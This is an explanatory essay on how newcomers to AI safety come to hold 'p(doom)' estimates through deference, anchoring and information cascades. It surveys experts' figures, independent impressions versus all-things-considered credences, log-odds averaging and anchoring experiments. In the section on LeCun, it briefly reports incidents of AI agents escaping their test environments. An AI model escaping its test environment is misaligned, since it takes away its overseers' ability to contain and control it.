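# How newcomers to AI safety borrow catastrophe probabilities from pessimistic figures

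## What an AI doom estimate is and how a newcomer comes to hold one

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term came into use on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and among researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and a far larger public in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put his own figure above 10%. Prominent people have published figures from roughly zero to more than 99%. Newcomers often see these figures before they learn the arguments behind them, and may soon start quoting one.

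### What the number means

P(doom) is how confident a person is that AI will cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 (it certainly won't) to 1 (it certainly will). Someone who says 10% should find the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, though this comparison only explains what the number means and isn't evidence for it. An airline's accident rate can be calculated by counting crashes and flights, but nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe that way. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer and blogger Gold (2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one.

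It is reasonable to hold degrees of belief, and in many fields we can grade them for accuracy. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Grading requires a clearly defined outcome and a deadline, as Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)*, drawing on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. It also requires waiting to see what happens, which Harford concedes is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everybody dies.

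Waiting would not settle much anyway. Suppose humanity is still here in 2036. Someone who gave extinction by that date a 10% chance gave survival 90%, while someone who gave extinction no chance gave survival 100%. Survival would therefore favour the zero estimate by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1. Against an estimate of 95%, the ratio would be 1 to 0.05, or 20, provided that the person who made it had given the same deadline. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the broader objection, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

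Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people trust a quantified risk more than a vague one because most published probabilities come from a tested method. AI doom estimates do not, it argues, so the number makes a guess look more reliable than it is. The essay does not object to forecasting in general or accuse anyone of bad faith. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has offered figures himself, told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These are good reasons to put little weight on the exact figures, but the figures still carry some information, since a person at 10% and a person at 0.01% disagree about the risk and would want governments to do different things.

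They may also be talking about different events, because people use "doom" for both catastrophic and existential outcomes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but humanity could recover, and existential when humanity either dies out or permanently loses its potential. The existential category includes futures in which people live under AI systems they can never again overrule.

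Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI models on human ratings of their answers, shows how much hangs on this. A collection of quotations, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, reproduces his figures from 2023. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. To humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years he gave 46%. One man with one set of opinions thus has two p(doom)s, the larger more than double the smaller, and a journalist could quote either truthfully. (His most recent statement contains neither. On joining OpenAI's board in September 2026 he wrote, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human,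 without more robust safeguards, and that most people could then die.)

Time spans vary just as much. Christiano's ten years start once the powerful AI exists. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024 over an "undefined time period". In 2023, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna was asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100, and she said about 20%, off the top of her head.

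### Figures from near zero to near certainty

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is at the bottom of the range. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported on October 1, 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but he gave no number or time span. In the interview, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents of AI agents escaping their test environments, which he blames on bad engineering. The estimate usually attributed to him dates from April 2024 and is below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

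Evan Hubinger's estimate is the most complete of these because it has a date, a defined outcome and a time span. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. On September 9, 2026, he posted that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally puts the chance at ">10% within the next decade". HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces a follow-up post in which he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves. Even this well-specified estimate was soon reported inconsistently. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the time span as "within the next decade" in the body but as "this decade",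 which ends several years sooner, in the summary at the top.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That estimate covers a wide range of outcomes and has no deadline. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for a percentage on September 12, 2026, he did not give one. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said he "used to talk in that way" but now finds it more useful to ask which choices lead to which outcomes. He said the chance of disaster is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones.

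Some invented numbers illustrate his point. If good and bad choices are equally likely, and disaster has a 2% chance after good choices and a 48% chance after bad ones, the overall chance is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 48% = 25%. Someone who thinks the choices make no difference could also arrive at 25%. *If Anyone Builds It* takes a much more pessimistic view than Amodei but raises nearly the same objection, that a high p(doom) may come from thinking that the world can't prevent a catastrophe or from thinking that it can but won't.

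That website accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Lists of p(doom)s generally give Yudkowsky's as "above 95%", with no date or time span. The outcome is clear, since Soares told Scripps News that they mean the last human drawing the last breath, and that he considers this the most likely result. But the title's prediction applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. The website also corrects Hinton, who had said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. It calls that level of confidence insane but doesn't give the right number. Casual listeners can certainly make the same mistake Hinton did and pass on a wrong figure.

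The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the top of the range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites him for a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI and gives no time span. His other published figures range from 99.9%, which some lists give as the chance within a hundred years, to 99.999999%. These figures are far apart as odds, though they look like variants of one opinion. A 99% chance of catastrophe leaves humanity one chance in a hundred of avoiding it, while 99.999999% leaves one in a hundred million.

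Current statements contain few probability estimates. LeCun, Amodei and Christiano have each spoken recently without giving one, and the figures still circulating under their names date from 2023 to 2025. Amodei declined to repeat his 25% estimate when asked, so a person who says today that "Amodei thinks it's 25%" is citing an earlier answer.

### Deference

Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, independently of their reasons. A patient defers when a dermatologist says a mole is harmless and he stops worrying without learning what she saw. People form most of their beliefs in a similar way. They learn their date of birth from their parents and the distance to the sun from a textbook, and they believe a bridge is sound because the authorities let buses cross it. Specialists also defer, as when a climate modeller relies on ice core dates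 that she could not have produced herself. Checking everything would take several lifetimes, and much of the checking would still require trusting other people's instruments.

Getting a belief from someone else doesn't count against it, but AI doom is awkward because people don't agree on whom to trust. Hanania observes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here there isn't one, with researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction spanning almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. An outsider who wants to defer to the experts therefore has to choose one, and that choice nearly settles the figure. LeCun's admirers will end up near zero and Yampolskiy's near 99%. Either way, the result is a borrowed estimate, a probability held mainly through deference. A person who says "basically zero" because LeCun does has borrowed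 as much as one who says "95%" because Yudkowsky does, though the second case gets more of the worried commentary.

### Four routes to 95%

Imagine a newcomer, Lena, who listens to a podcast about AI. The guest has worked on the subject for twenty years and puts p(doom) at 95%. A month later a friend asks her how worried people should be, and she says, "About 95% that it kills us." She could have come to give that answer in at least four different ways.

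Lena may have been persuaded by the guest's argument. The guest said that companies are building ever more capable systems, that nobody knows how to make a system much smarter than people care about what people want, and that such a system would treat humans as obstacles. Lena went over each step, looked up some objections and thought the argument held. Her worry now depends on those steps and should shrink if one of them fails, though she took some premises on trust, such as what happens inside the companies. The argument might convince a careful listener that catastrophe is "very likely", but it gives no reason to choose 95% over 85%, so she probably still took her exact figure from the guest.

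Or she deferred to the guest. She didn't follow half of the technical discussion, but he seemed honest and had studied the question for two decades, and she had not studied it at all. Her figure depends on her opinion of him. If he lowered his to 40%, she would lower hers too, and she should also revise it when she learns how many equally qualified people think he is wrong.

Lena has no settled view of the argument or of the guest, but she doesn't need one to be affected by anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. When her friend asked for a percentage, she had 95% in her head and stayed near it. If the first podcast had featured someone at 15%, she might have said 20%. Specialists' answers may also be anchored. In a 2023 interview quoted on the If Anyone Builds It site, the interviewer gave his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%, to Jan Leike, who then co-led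 OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. Leike replied that he would probably give that range too. We can't tell from the transcript whether he already thought so.

In the remaining history, Lena was already frightened, by the news or by temperament, before she heard the podcast. She went looking for people who took the fear seriously, and they recommended the episode. She found the source because of her fear, and the number then let her state what she already felt and show where she belonged. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* caricatures AI researchers who introduce themselves by their estimates ("I'm an under 10% guy"), and *If Anyone Builds It* complains of people in Silicon Valley who trade p(doom)s like baseball cards. The first is hostile commentary and the second an impression, so neither shows how common the habit is, but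 both describe a use for the number that has little to do with forecasting.

Lena's friend hears the same words however she came to hold her estimate. To tell the possible histories apart, he would need to know what she would have said if the guest had made the same argument but named 60%, if he had named 95% and given no argument, or if she had never heard the episode. She may not know herself. A month later she can probably recite some of the guest's reasons, but she could have picked those up after adopting the figure, so reciting them doesn't prove that they persuaded her. Real cases will also be mixtures, such as a frightened person who finds a guest trustworthy and follows part of what he says.

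Lena may also have left out a condition when she repeated the guest's 95%. If the guest meant a conditional claim like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, the figure applied only if somebody builds superintelligence. A listener who accepted that claim, but thought there was only a 50% chance that anybody will build it, should put the danger from superintelligence at 0.5 × 95%, or about 48%, which is half the figure Lena repeated.

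Cases like hers raise two questions. The first is factual and asks how much of what newcomers say about AI doom is borrowed, rather than the result of persuasion, anchoring or a fear they already had. The second is when it is reasonable for someone who cannot judge the arguments to borrow an estimate. Answering one doesn't answer the other, because a wholly borrowed estimate may still be the best its holder could get, and may be better than one worked out alone.

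## Theory: your own impression, other people's opinions and double counting

Lena's friend could learn more by asking her two questions instead of one. The first is how likely she would think an AI catastrophe is if she didn't count other people's opinions as evidence. Her answer is her independent impression. The second is how likely she thinks it is now, knowing that the podcast guest says 95% and that other people with good credentials say 1%. Her answer to this is her all-things-considered credence, the probability she gives after also weighing other people's opinions and how reliable she thinks those people are. The two answers can be quite different without contradicting each other.

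An independent impression may include other people's reasons. If the guest explained why nobody can check what goals a very capable system has, and Lena understood the explanation and found it convincing, it has changed her own view. But she has to leave out the mere fact that a man with twenty years in the field believes it.

### Where the distinction comes from

EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the idea to a comment that Rolf Nelson left on the blog Overcoming Bias in April 2008. Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person held before factoring in the opinions of others. Hal Finney then asked for suggestions in a post on the same blog. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote there, proposed "independent belief" and "first impression". Yudkowsky, whose own opinions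 people often borrow, proposed "independent impression", which eventually became the usual term.

A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk drew the line more strictly in a LessWrong post. They wanted people to separate "individual impressions", based only on evidence they had verified themselves, from "beliefs", which also use evidence from other people's impressions. Hanson liked the proposal but saw a difficulty. He asked whether it counted as an impression or a belief if he had recently looked something up in an encyclopedia, while somebody else only vaguely remembered doing so long ago.

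There is no sharp answer, which is a serious problem for AI because hardly anybody outside the AI companies has verified how those companies train and test their models. Under the strict rule, Lena would have almost no impression of her own, and neither would many researchers. A looser rule is more useful here. It lets her accept testimony about facts, such as what a company found when it tested a model, but excludes other people's opinions on the question she is trying to answer.

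According to the EA Forum, people made little use of the distinction until about 2017, when the AI researcher Katja Grace applied it in several blog posts. One was about track records, where the distinction matters because someone who always copies a good forecaster will build up a good record that is no evidence of their own judgment. The same year, Gregory Lewis drew an equivalent distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". He was defending epistemic modesty, roughly the view that you shouldn't favour your own opinion just because it is yours.

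In a 2021 post on the same forum, Michael Aird turned the distinction into a set of norms for discussion. He tries to track his impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs and to make clear which he is reporting. He tries to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when people with more expertise disagree with it, but to base his decisions on the all-things-considered belief. For example, his impression was that a dystopia from which humanity never recovers might well be more likely than extinction, but few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree. He therefore moved his belief some way towards theirs and let the adjusted belief guide his research and career, while still sometimes mentioning his impression. He wrote that if nobody shared such impressions, his community might end up with beliefs that were too certain and too alike.

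One reader argued that impressions should guide research and career choices too, and Aird accepted part of the argument. The argument is reasonable, because if a hundred researchers all act on the same pooled opinion, they will all work on the same problem, and one unusual project may be worth more to the group than a hundredth project on that problem. It is much weaker for a frightened newcomer deciding whether to cash in her pension, since nobody else benefits if she chooses differently from other people.

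Aird's norms are also hard to follow for someone like Lena, who can't unhear the guest's number.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton gave both kinds of figure in a single answer at a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. He said he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, but doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He added that a plausible figure that takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows is "sort of 10 to 20%". His independent impression was therefore above 50%, and his all-things-considered credence was 10 to 20%. Although Hinton is among the most respected scientists in the field, taking account of other people's opinions cut his odds by at least three quarters, from above 1:1 to between 1:9 and 1:4.

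People who quote Hinton usually pass on one figure. The collection of expert statements on the If Anyone Builds It website gives only "more than 50 percent". It correctly describes this as a personal estimate, but a reader of that page would conclude that Hinton thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, and would not learn that he discounts the figure heavily.

Most other listeners hear the lower range. Hinton said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025 that he often gives 10 to 20%, "but that's just gut" (transcript published by The Singju Post, 2025). He called both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions extreme and placed the probability between them. He repeated the range in September 2026, in the interview behind NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, and again called it a gut feeling. Someone who hears only this range doesn't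 learn how likely catastrophe seems to Hinton when he judges the arguments by himself. She may also think he agrees about those arguments with a colleague who gives 15%, when the colleague may have reached that number without deferring to anybody.

Hinton's 10 to 20% may not have meant the same thing each time. In 2024 he presented it as a summary of what the people he knows think. In 2025 he called it gut feeling and explained that humans are still building these systems and are "pretty ingenious", which sounds more like his own impression. *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, in the Austrian magazine News, gives a third account. He sets himself apart from deniers at zero and prophets of doom at 99%, and uses the number to describe a possibility that people should take seriously, though nobody can really pin it down statistically. He was blunter in a Guardian interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather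 of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, saying that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". A number chosen to convey seriousness isn't precise enough for much calculation. The 2024 answer is still the best guide to how his two opinions relate, because that is where he separated them.

A listener should choose between Hinton's two estimates based on how she plans to use them. If she will consult no other expert, the lower range is better because it already takes other people's opinions into account, though only those of people he knows. If she is collecting estimates from Hinton, LeCun and a dozen others to combine herself, she needs Hinton's figure above 50%. LeCun is a friend of Hinton's, so his opinion presumably helped lower Hinton's estimate to 10 to 20%. Combining that range with LeCun's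 own estimate would count LeCun's opinion twice.

### Averaging probabilities

To see how much harm this does, we need a way of combining estimates. The obvious way is to average the percentages, but the average barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person says 50% and a sceptic says 1%, the average is 25.5%. If the sceptic says one in a million instead, the average only falls to about 25%, even though the sceptic's estimate is ten thousand times smaller.

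Log-odds averaging is sensitive to such differences. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 95% is 19 to 1 and 5% is 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: 0 for 50%, about +2.94 for 95% and about −2.94 for 5%. You average the log-odds and convert the result, L, back to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−L). Combining 50% with 1% gives about 9%, and combining 50% with one in a million gives about 0.1%.

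The method can't handle certainty. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so one estimate of exactly zero makes the group's average zero, however large the group. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, according to NDTV Profit. Anyone who wants to include him has to read his zero as "very small" and pick a number, and the average will depend heavily on that choice.

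An example with invented figures shows how large the mistake with Hinton's lower range could be. One researcher's impression is 50% and a sceptic's is 1%. The researcher hears the sceptic out, gives both opinions equal weight by averaging their log-odds, and from then on tells people 9%. A newcomer unaware of this averages the researcher's 9% with the sceptic's 1% in the same way and gets 3%. She believes she has weighted the two people's impressions equally, but the sceptic's has three quarters of the weight.

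### One pessimist and four friends

The same mistake can push an estimate up, and the error grows when several people have deferred to one person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%, four of his friends each put it at 5%, and all five reached their estimates independently. A newcomer who averages their log-odds gets (2.94 − 4 × 2.94)/5, or about −1.77, which is a probability of about 15%.

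The friends then spend an evening with the pessimist. He gives them no new evidence or arguments, but he is impressive, and each of them moves halfway towards him in log-odds. Halfway between −2.94 and +2.94 is 0, so each friend now says 50%, while the pessimist's estimate hasn't changed. A second newcomer arrives the next day and averages the five opinions as the first one did.

| | Before the evening | After the evening |
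|---|---|---|
| The pessimist | 95% | 95% |
| Each of the four friends | 5% | 50% |
| Log-odds average of the five | about 15% | about 64% |
| Ordinary average of the five | 23% | 59% |

The second newcomer concludes that catastrophe is more likely than not, even though she has learned nothing about AI that the first one didn't know. The ordinary average also jumps, so the use of log-odds isn't the cause. She is double counting, treating several opinions as separate evidence when they come from one source. She thinks each of the five has a fifth of the weight, but the pessimist has his own fifth plus half of each friend's, for a total of 60%, which leaves 10% for each friend's original opinion.

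This can happen even if the friends aren't gullible. Suppose each of them had instead treated all five as equally good judges and moved only to the group's average of 15%. If the pessimist still didn't move, the newcomer would get about 30%, double the correct figure. If he moved to 15% too, she would get 15%. The distortion comes from some people deferring while others don't, which gives the stubborn ones more influence whether or not they know more. A stubborn optimist would distort the average in the same way. One optimist at 5% with four friends at 95% would give an average of 85% before the evening and 36% after it.

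The friends' change of mind may itself be evidence that the pessimist is worth listening to. They know him, and four sensible people probably wouldn't move that far for a crank, so a newcomer who knows nothing else about him might reasonably take their trust as a recommendation. But she should decide how much weight to give him because of it, and give him that weight only once, rather than let him have 60% by accident while she thinks he has 20%. The recommendation may also be worth less than it seems, if each friend trusted him partly because the other three did.

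To correct her estimate, she would have to know who had listened to whom and how far each of them had moved. She wouldn't need to know this if her friends followed Aird's norms. If each of them said "my own impression is 5%, but since talking to him I'd act on 50%", she could average the impressions and recover the 15%. But in ordinary conversation people just say 50%. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has complained about longer chains of this kind, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring.

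Real chains are messier than the invented one, but short ones aren't hard to find. On September 9, 2026, BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he believed Hubinger's published estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Someone who followed the news that week could easily have concluded that two scientists had each put the risk at 10% within ten years. More accurately, Hubinger chose the number and the deadline, and Hinton, when asked, didn't object. Hinton's answer is still some evidence, because he had been giving a range that starts at 10% long before Hubinger's post. But that range had no deadline, and he could also have called 5% a reasonable estimate.

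### Information cascades

In the example of the pessimist, everybody began with an opinion and the newcomer could hear all of them. Two economics papers showed in 1992 that sensible people can do worse than this, so that a crowd of any size ends up following its first one or two members. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* gives the example of a hundred people who choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants. General reputation very slightly favours restaurant A. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A happens to choose first, and she goes into A. The second person can infer her tip from her choice. It cancels out his own, so he falls back on reputation and goes into A too. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whichever tip he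 had, so she learns nothing from his choice and does the same. All hundred eat at A, although B is almost certainly better.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, which gave the effect its name. In an informational cascade, people follow earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way, so later choices add no information.

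Suppose the truth is either "high" or "low", both are equally likely at the start, and people give their verdicts in turn. Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three. They can hear the earlier verdicts but can't see the signals behind them. A "high" signal doubles the odds that the truth is "high", and a "low" signal halves them.

The first person has only her signal and reports it. The second combines her verdict with his own signal. If they agree, he says the same as she did. If they conflict, his evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that he goes with his own signal. Two verdicts of "high" therefore mean two "high" signals, and the odds stand at 4 to 1. Now the third person gets a "low" signal. It halves the odds, which leaves 2 to 1 in favour of "high", so she says "high" against her own evidence, and she is right to. (In the original model, a person with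 balanced evidence tosses a coin. The second verdict then reveals a little less and the odds come to 5 to 4, but she still says "high".)

She would also have said "high" if her signal had been "high", so the fourth person learns nothing from her. He is in the same position she was and has to say "high" whatever his own signal is, and so does everybody after him. When a hundred people have said "high", their verdicts contain only as much evidence as the first two did, and the chance that they are right is 80%. If they had all shared their signals instead, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

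Bikhchandani and his colleagues stressed that a cascade is fragile, because the unanimity rests on only two signals. If two "low" signals became public, the next person would be back at even odds and would follow her own signal, however many people had said "high" before her. If the crowd had really pooled a hundred signals, two more would barely change its estimate.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with real people in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light, so a ball drawn at random matched its urn's majority colour two times in three. The experimenters picked an urn at random without saying which. Each participant drew a ball in private and then announced a guess that the others could hear, and everyone who guessed correctly earned money. When the early guesses agreed,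 a participant who then drew the other colour had to choose between following the ball and following the crowd. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses had made following the crowd the better bet, though some people stuck with their own ball. This is good evidence that people will set aside their own evidence when earlier choices outweigh it, at least when they know exactly how reliable everybody's evidence is, which nobody knows in the case of AI doom.

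### How far AI estimates resemble a cascade

The cascade models depend on people announcing only a verdict, but a p(doom) conveys much more than that. If the three people from the "high" and "low" example had given probabilities, the first would have said 67% and the second 80%. The third, with her "low" signal, would have said 67%, and no cascade would have started because everybody could have inferred her signal from the fall.

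That rescue works only for a listener who knows the order in which they spoke and who had heard whom. A newcomer who hears 67%, 80% and 67% on three different podcasts doesn't know this. She may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence and multiply the odds, which would be correct if they were separate. (Averaging suits people who have weighed the same evidence differently, while separate draws from an urn each add new evidence.) Multiplying 2, 4 and 2 gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The correct answer for two "high" signals and one "low" is 2 to 1, or 67%. She would have reached it by multiplying if the three had reported their independent impressions, which were 67%, 67% and 33%. So stating degrees of belief prevents the cascade, but listeners can still count the same evidence more than once.

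Some of what people do about AI risk is also a yes-or-no choice, such as signing a statement, resigning from a company or changing careers, and others see only that they did it. If Anyone Builds It notes that all the researchers it quotes signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Krakovna, at about 20%, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%. A later signatory who saw only the list of names could tell that both thought the risk worth acting on, but not that they disagreed about whether humanity would probably survive. It is unknown whether anybody signed because of the earlier names, but the models do apply to this kind of act.

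People in AI safety also give each other reasons, which Anderson and Holt's participants couldn't do. Somebody who says 95% will usually explain why, and a listener who finds a flaw in the explanation can point it out even after a hundred others have accepted it. This is like being able to show everyone the ball, which should stop a cascade. A single good objection can then have the same effect as the two public "low" signals. Reasons can be double counted too. If Lena hears the same argument from five people, she should be no more convinced after the fifth telling than after the first, unless the fifth answers an objection that the others left open.

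But this protection depends on listeners being able to tell good reasons from bad ones. A newcomer who can't follow the technical discussion has to treat the reasons much as the participants treated the other players' guesses, as a sign of what the speaker believes. The models therefore describe her better than they describe the researchers she is listening to.

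## Experiments on individuals: anchoring and advice taking

In the cascade models, people move towards someone else's verdict because they learn something from it. Psychologists have found that people also move towards numbers they know are irrelevant, and the size of this effect is important for someone who first hears about AI risk from a podcast guest saying "95%".

### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Before each question they spun a wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, while the participant watched. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave an estimate. The wheel obviously had nothing to do with Africa, but the group that saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of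 25%, and the group that saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45%. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the gap. (Yudkowsky retells the experiment in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on LessWrong, so some of the people who now quote his p(doom) may have learned about anchoring from him.)

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from a number, adjust it in the right direction and stop too soon. People can produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, presumably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The correct answer is 40,320. For probabilities, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that even odds are a natural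 starting point. Someone who has never heard a p(doom) might therefore still anchor on 50%, the middle of the scale, when a friend asks for one.

### Measuring the pull

The wheel shows that anchoring happens, but a gap of 20 points means little unless we know how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), worked out a standard procedure. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. For each quantity they then picked a low anchor that was higher than only 15% of those estimates, and a high anchor that was higher than 85% of them. New participants said whether the true value was above or below one of the two anchors, and then estimated it. The anchoring index compares the two groups:

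anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians ended up as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman's mean was 0.49, so their groups' medians were on average about half as far apart as the anchors.

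The same index came out higher outside the laboratory. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, ran their experiment inside Play the Future, a phone game in which people predict things like flight times and share prices for points. Over about a month, 549 players made some 13,000 predictions without knowing that they were in an experiment. Everybody saw one hint, and a player could unlock another, which gave a high figure to one randomly chosen group and a low figure to the other. For a question about Tesla's share price, for instance, the low hint was the previous Tuesday's low of $326.00 and the high hint was that day's high of $343.55. The mean index was 0.61. At that rate, two groups shown those Tesla prices would make predictions about $10.70 apart, although both prices came from the same day's trading. (The share price turned out to be $310.86, below both.)

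Players shifted their answers about as much regardless of how often they played or how good their record was. They mostly disregarded a first hint that had nothing to do with the question, so lack of effort didn't explain the shift either.

For twelve further questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the factual hint with an invented forecast attributed to a member of the game's staff, such as "Sally". These forecasts moved people more than the facts had, and the predictions within each group were closer together. This resembles Lena's situation more than the wheel does, because she also heard a forecast from somebody who seemed to know. But it is weaker evidence of irrationality, because the players had chosen to unlock the hint, the factual hints were relevant, and someone who works for a prediction game might well be good at predictions.

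### Replications and weak spots

Anchoring has held up well when other laboratories have repeated the experiments, unlike many famous findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples from several countries. To test anchoring, they used four of the 1995 questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made little difference.

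Studies that find nothing often stay unpublished, which can make an effect look larger than it is. To deal with this, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) collected the raw data from 96 studies, including some unpublished ones, in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*. The data contain 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people. The size of the anchoring effect did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without a plan registered in advance.

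The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes. The average difference between high-anchor and low-anchor groups, or between anchored and unanchored ones, was 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of this size puts about 80% of a high-anchor group above the average of the low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias. But chance explains almost none of the variation between results, so the average is a poor prediction for any new experiment.

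Some of this variation depends on the kind of number used as an anchor. The review found weaker effects, or none, for random numbers and for numbers in a different unit from the answer. The well-known wheel of fortune experiment is therefore not typical. Effects were also weak or absent for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be present while someone makes an estimate. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a blog about replication, reaches a similar conclusion about these. A headline about a 95% fall in a price probably won't affect anyone's p(doom), but a guest who says 95% in answer to the same question Lena will later face could affect hers.

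The review compared experiments that differed in many ways, so it can't show which difference changed the anchoring effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem by randomly varying the conditions among 1,968 people. Anchors had less effect when they carried less information about the answer or when participants received help resisting them. They had more effect when they were extreme or when participants had something else to keep in mind. Incentives made little or no difference, which agrees with the 1974 result and suggests that something else caused the review's weaker effects under incentives.

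In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question were anchored less. This suggests that newcomers may be more prone to anchoring, but knowledge wasn't assigned at random, so the result doesn't show that knowledge caused the difference. Knowledge also doesn't protect people completely. In the experiments reported in *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced what people said about their own recent behaviour.

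Röseler, Weber and colleagues found, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, that a person strongly swayed by an anchor on one question isn't reliably swayed as much on the next. There is currently no evidence that being easily anchored is a personality trait, so we can't pick out gullible people and warn them. We also can't conclude from Lena's 95% that she is suggestible, or from her friend's calm that he isn't.

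### What an index of 0.5 would mean for p(doom)

Suppose that estimates of AI risk are anchored as strongly as answers to Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, with an anchoring index of 0.5. If one group of newcomers first sees 95% and another first sees 5%, seeing that one number should put the groups' median estimates 0.5 × (95 − 5) = 45 percentage points apart.

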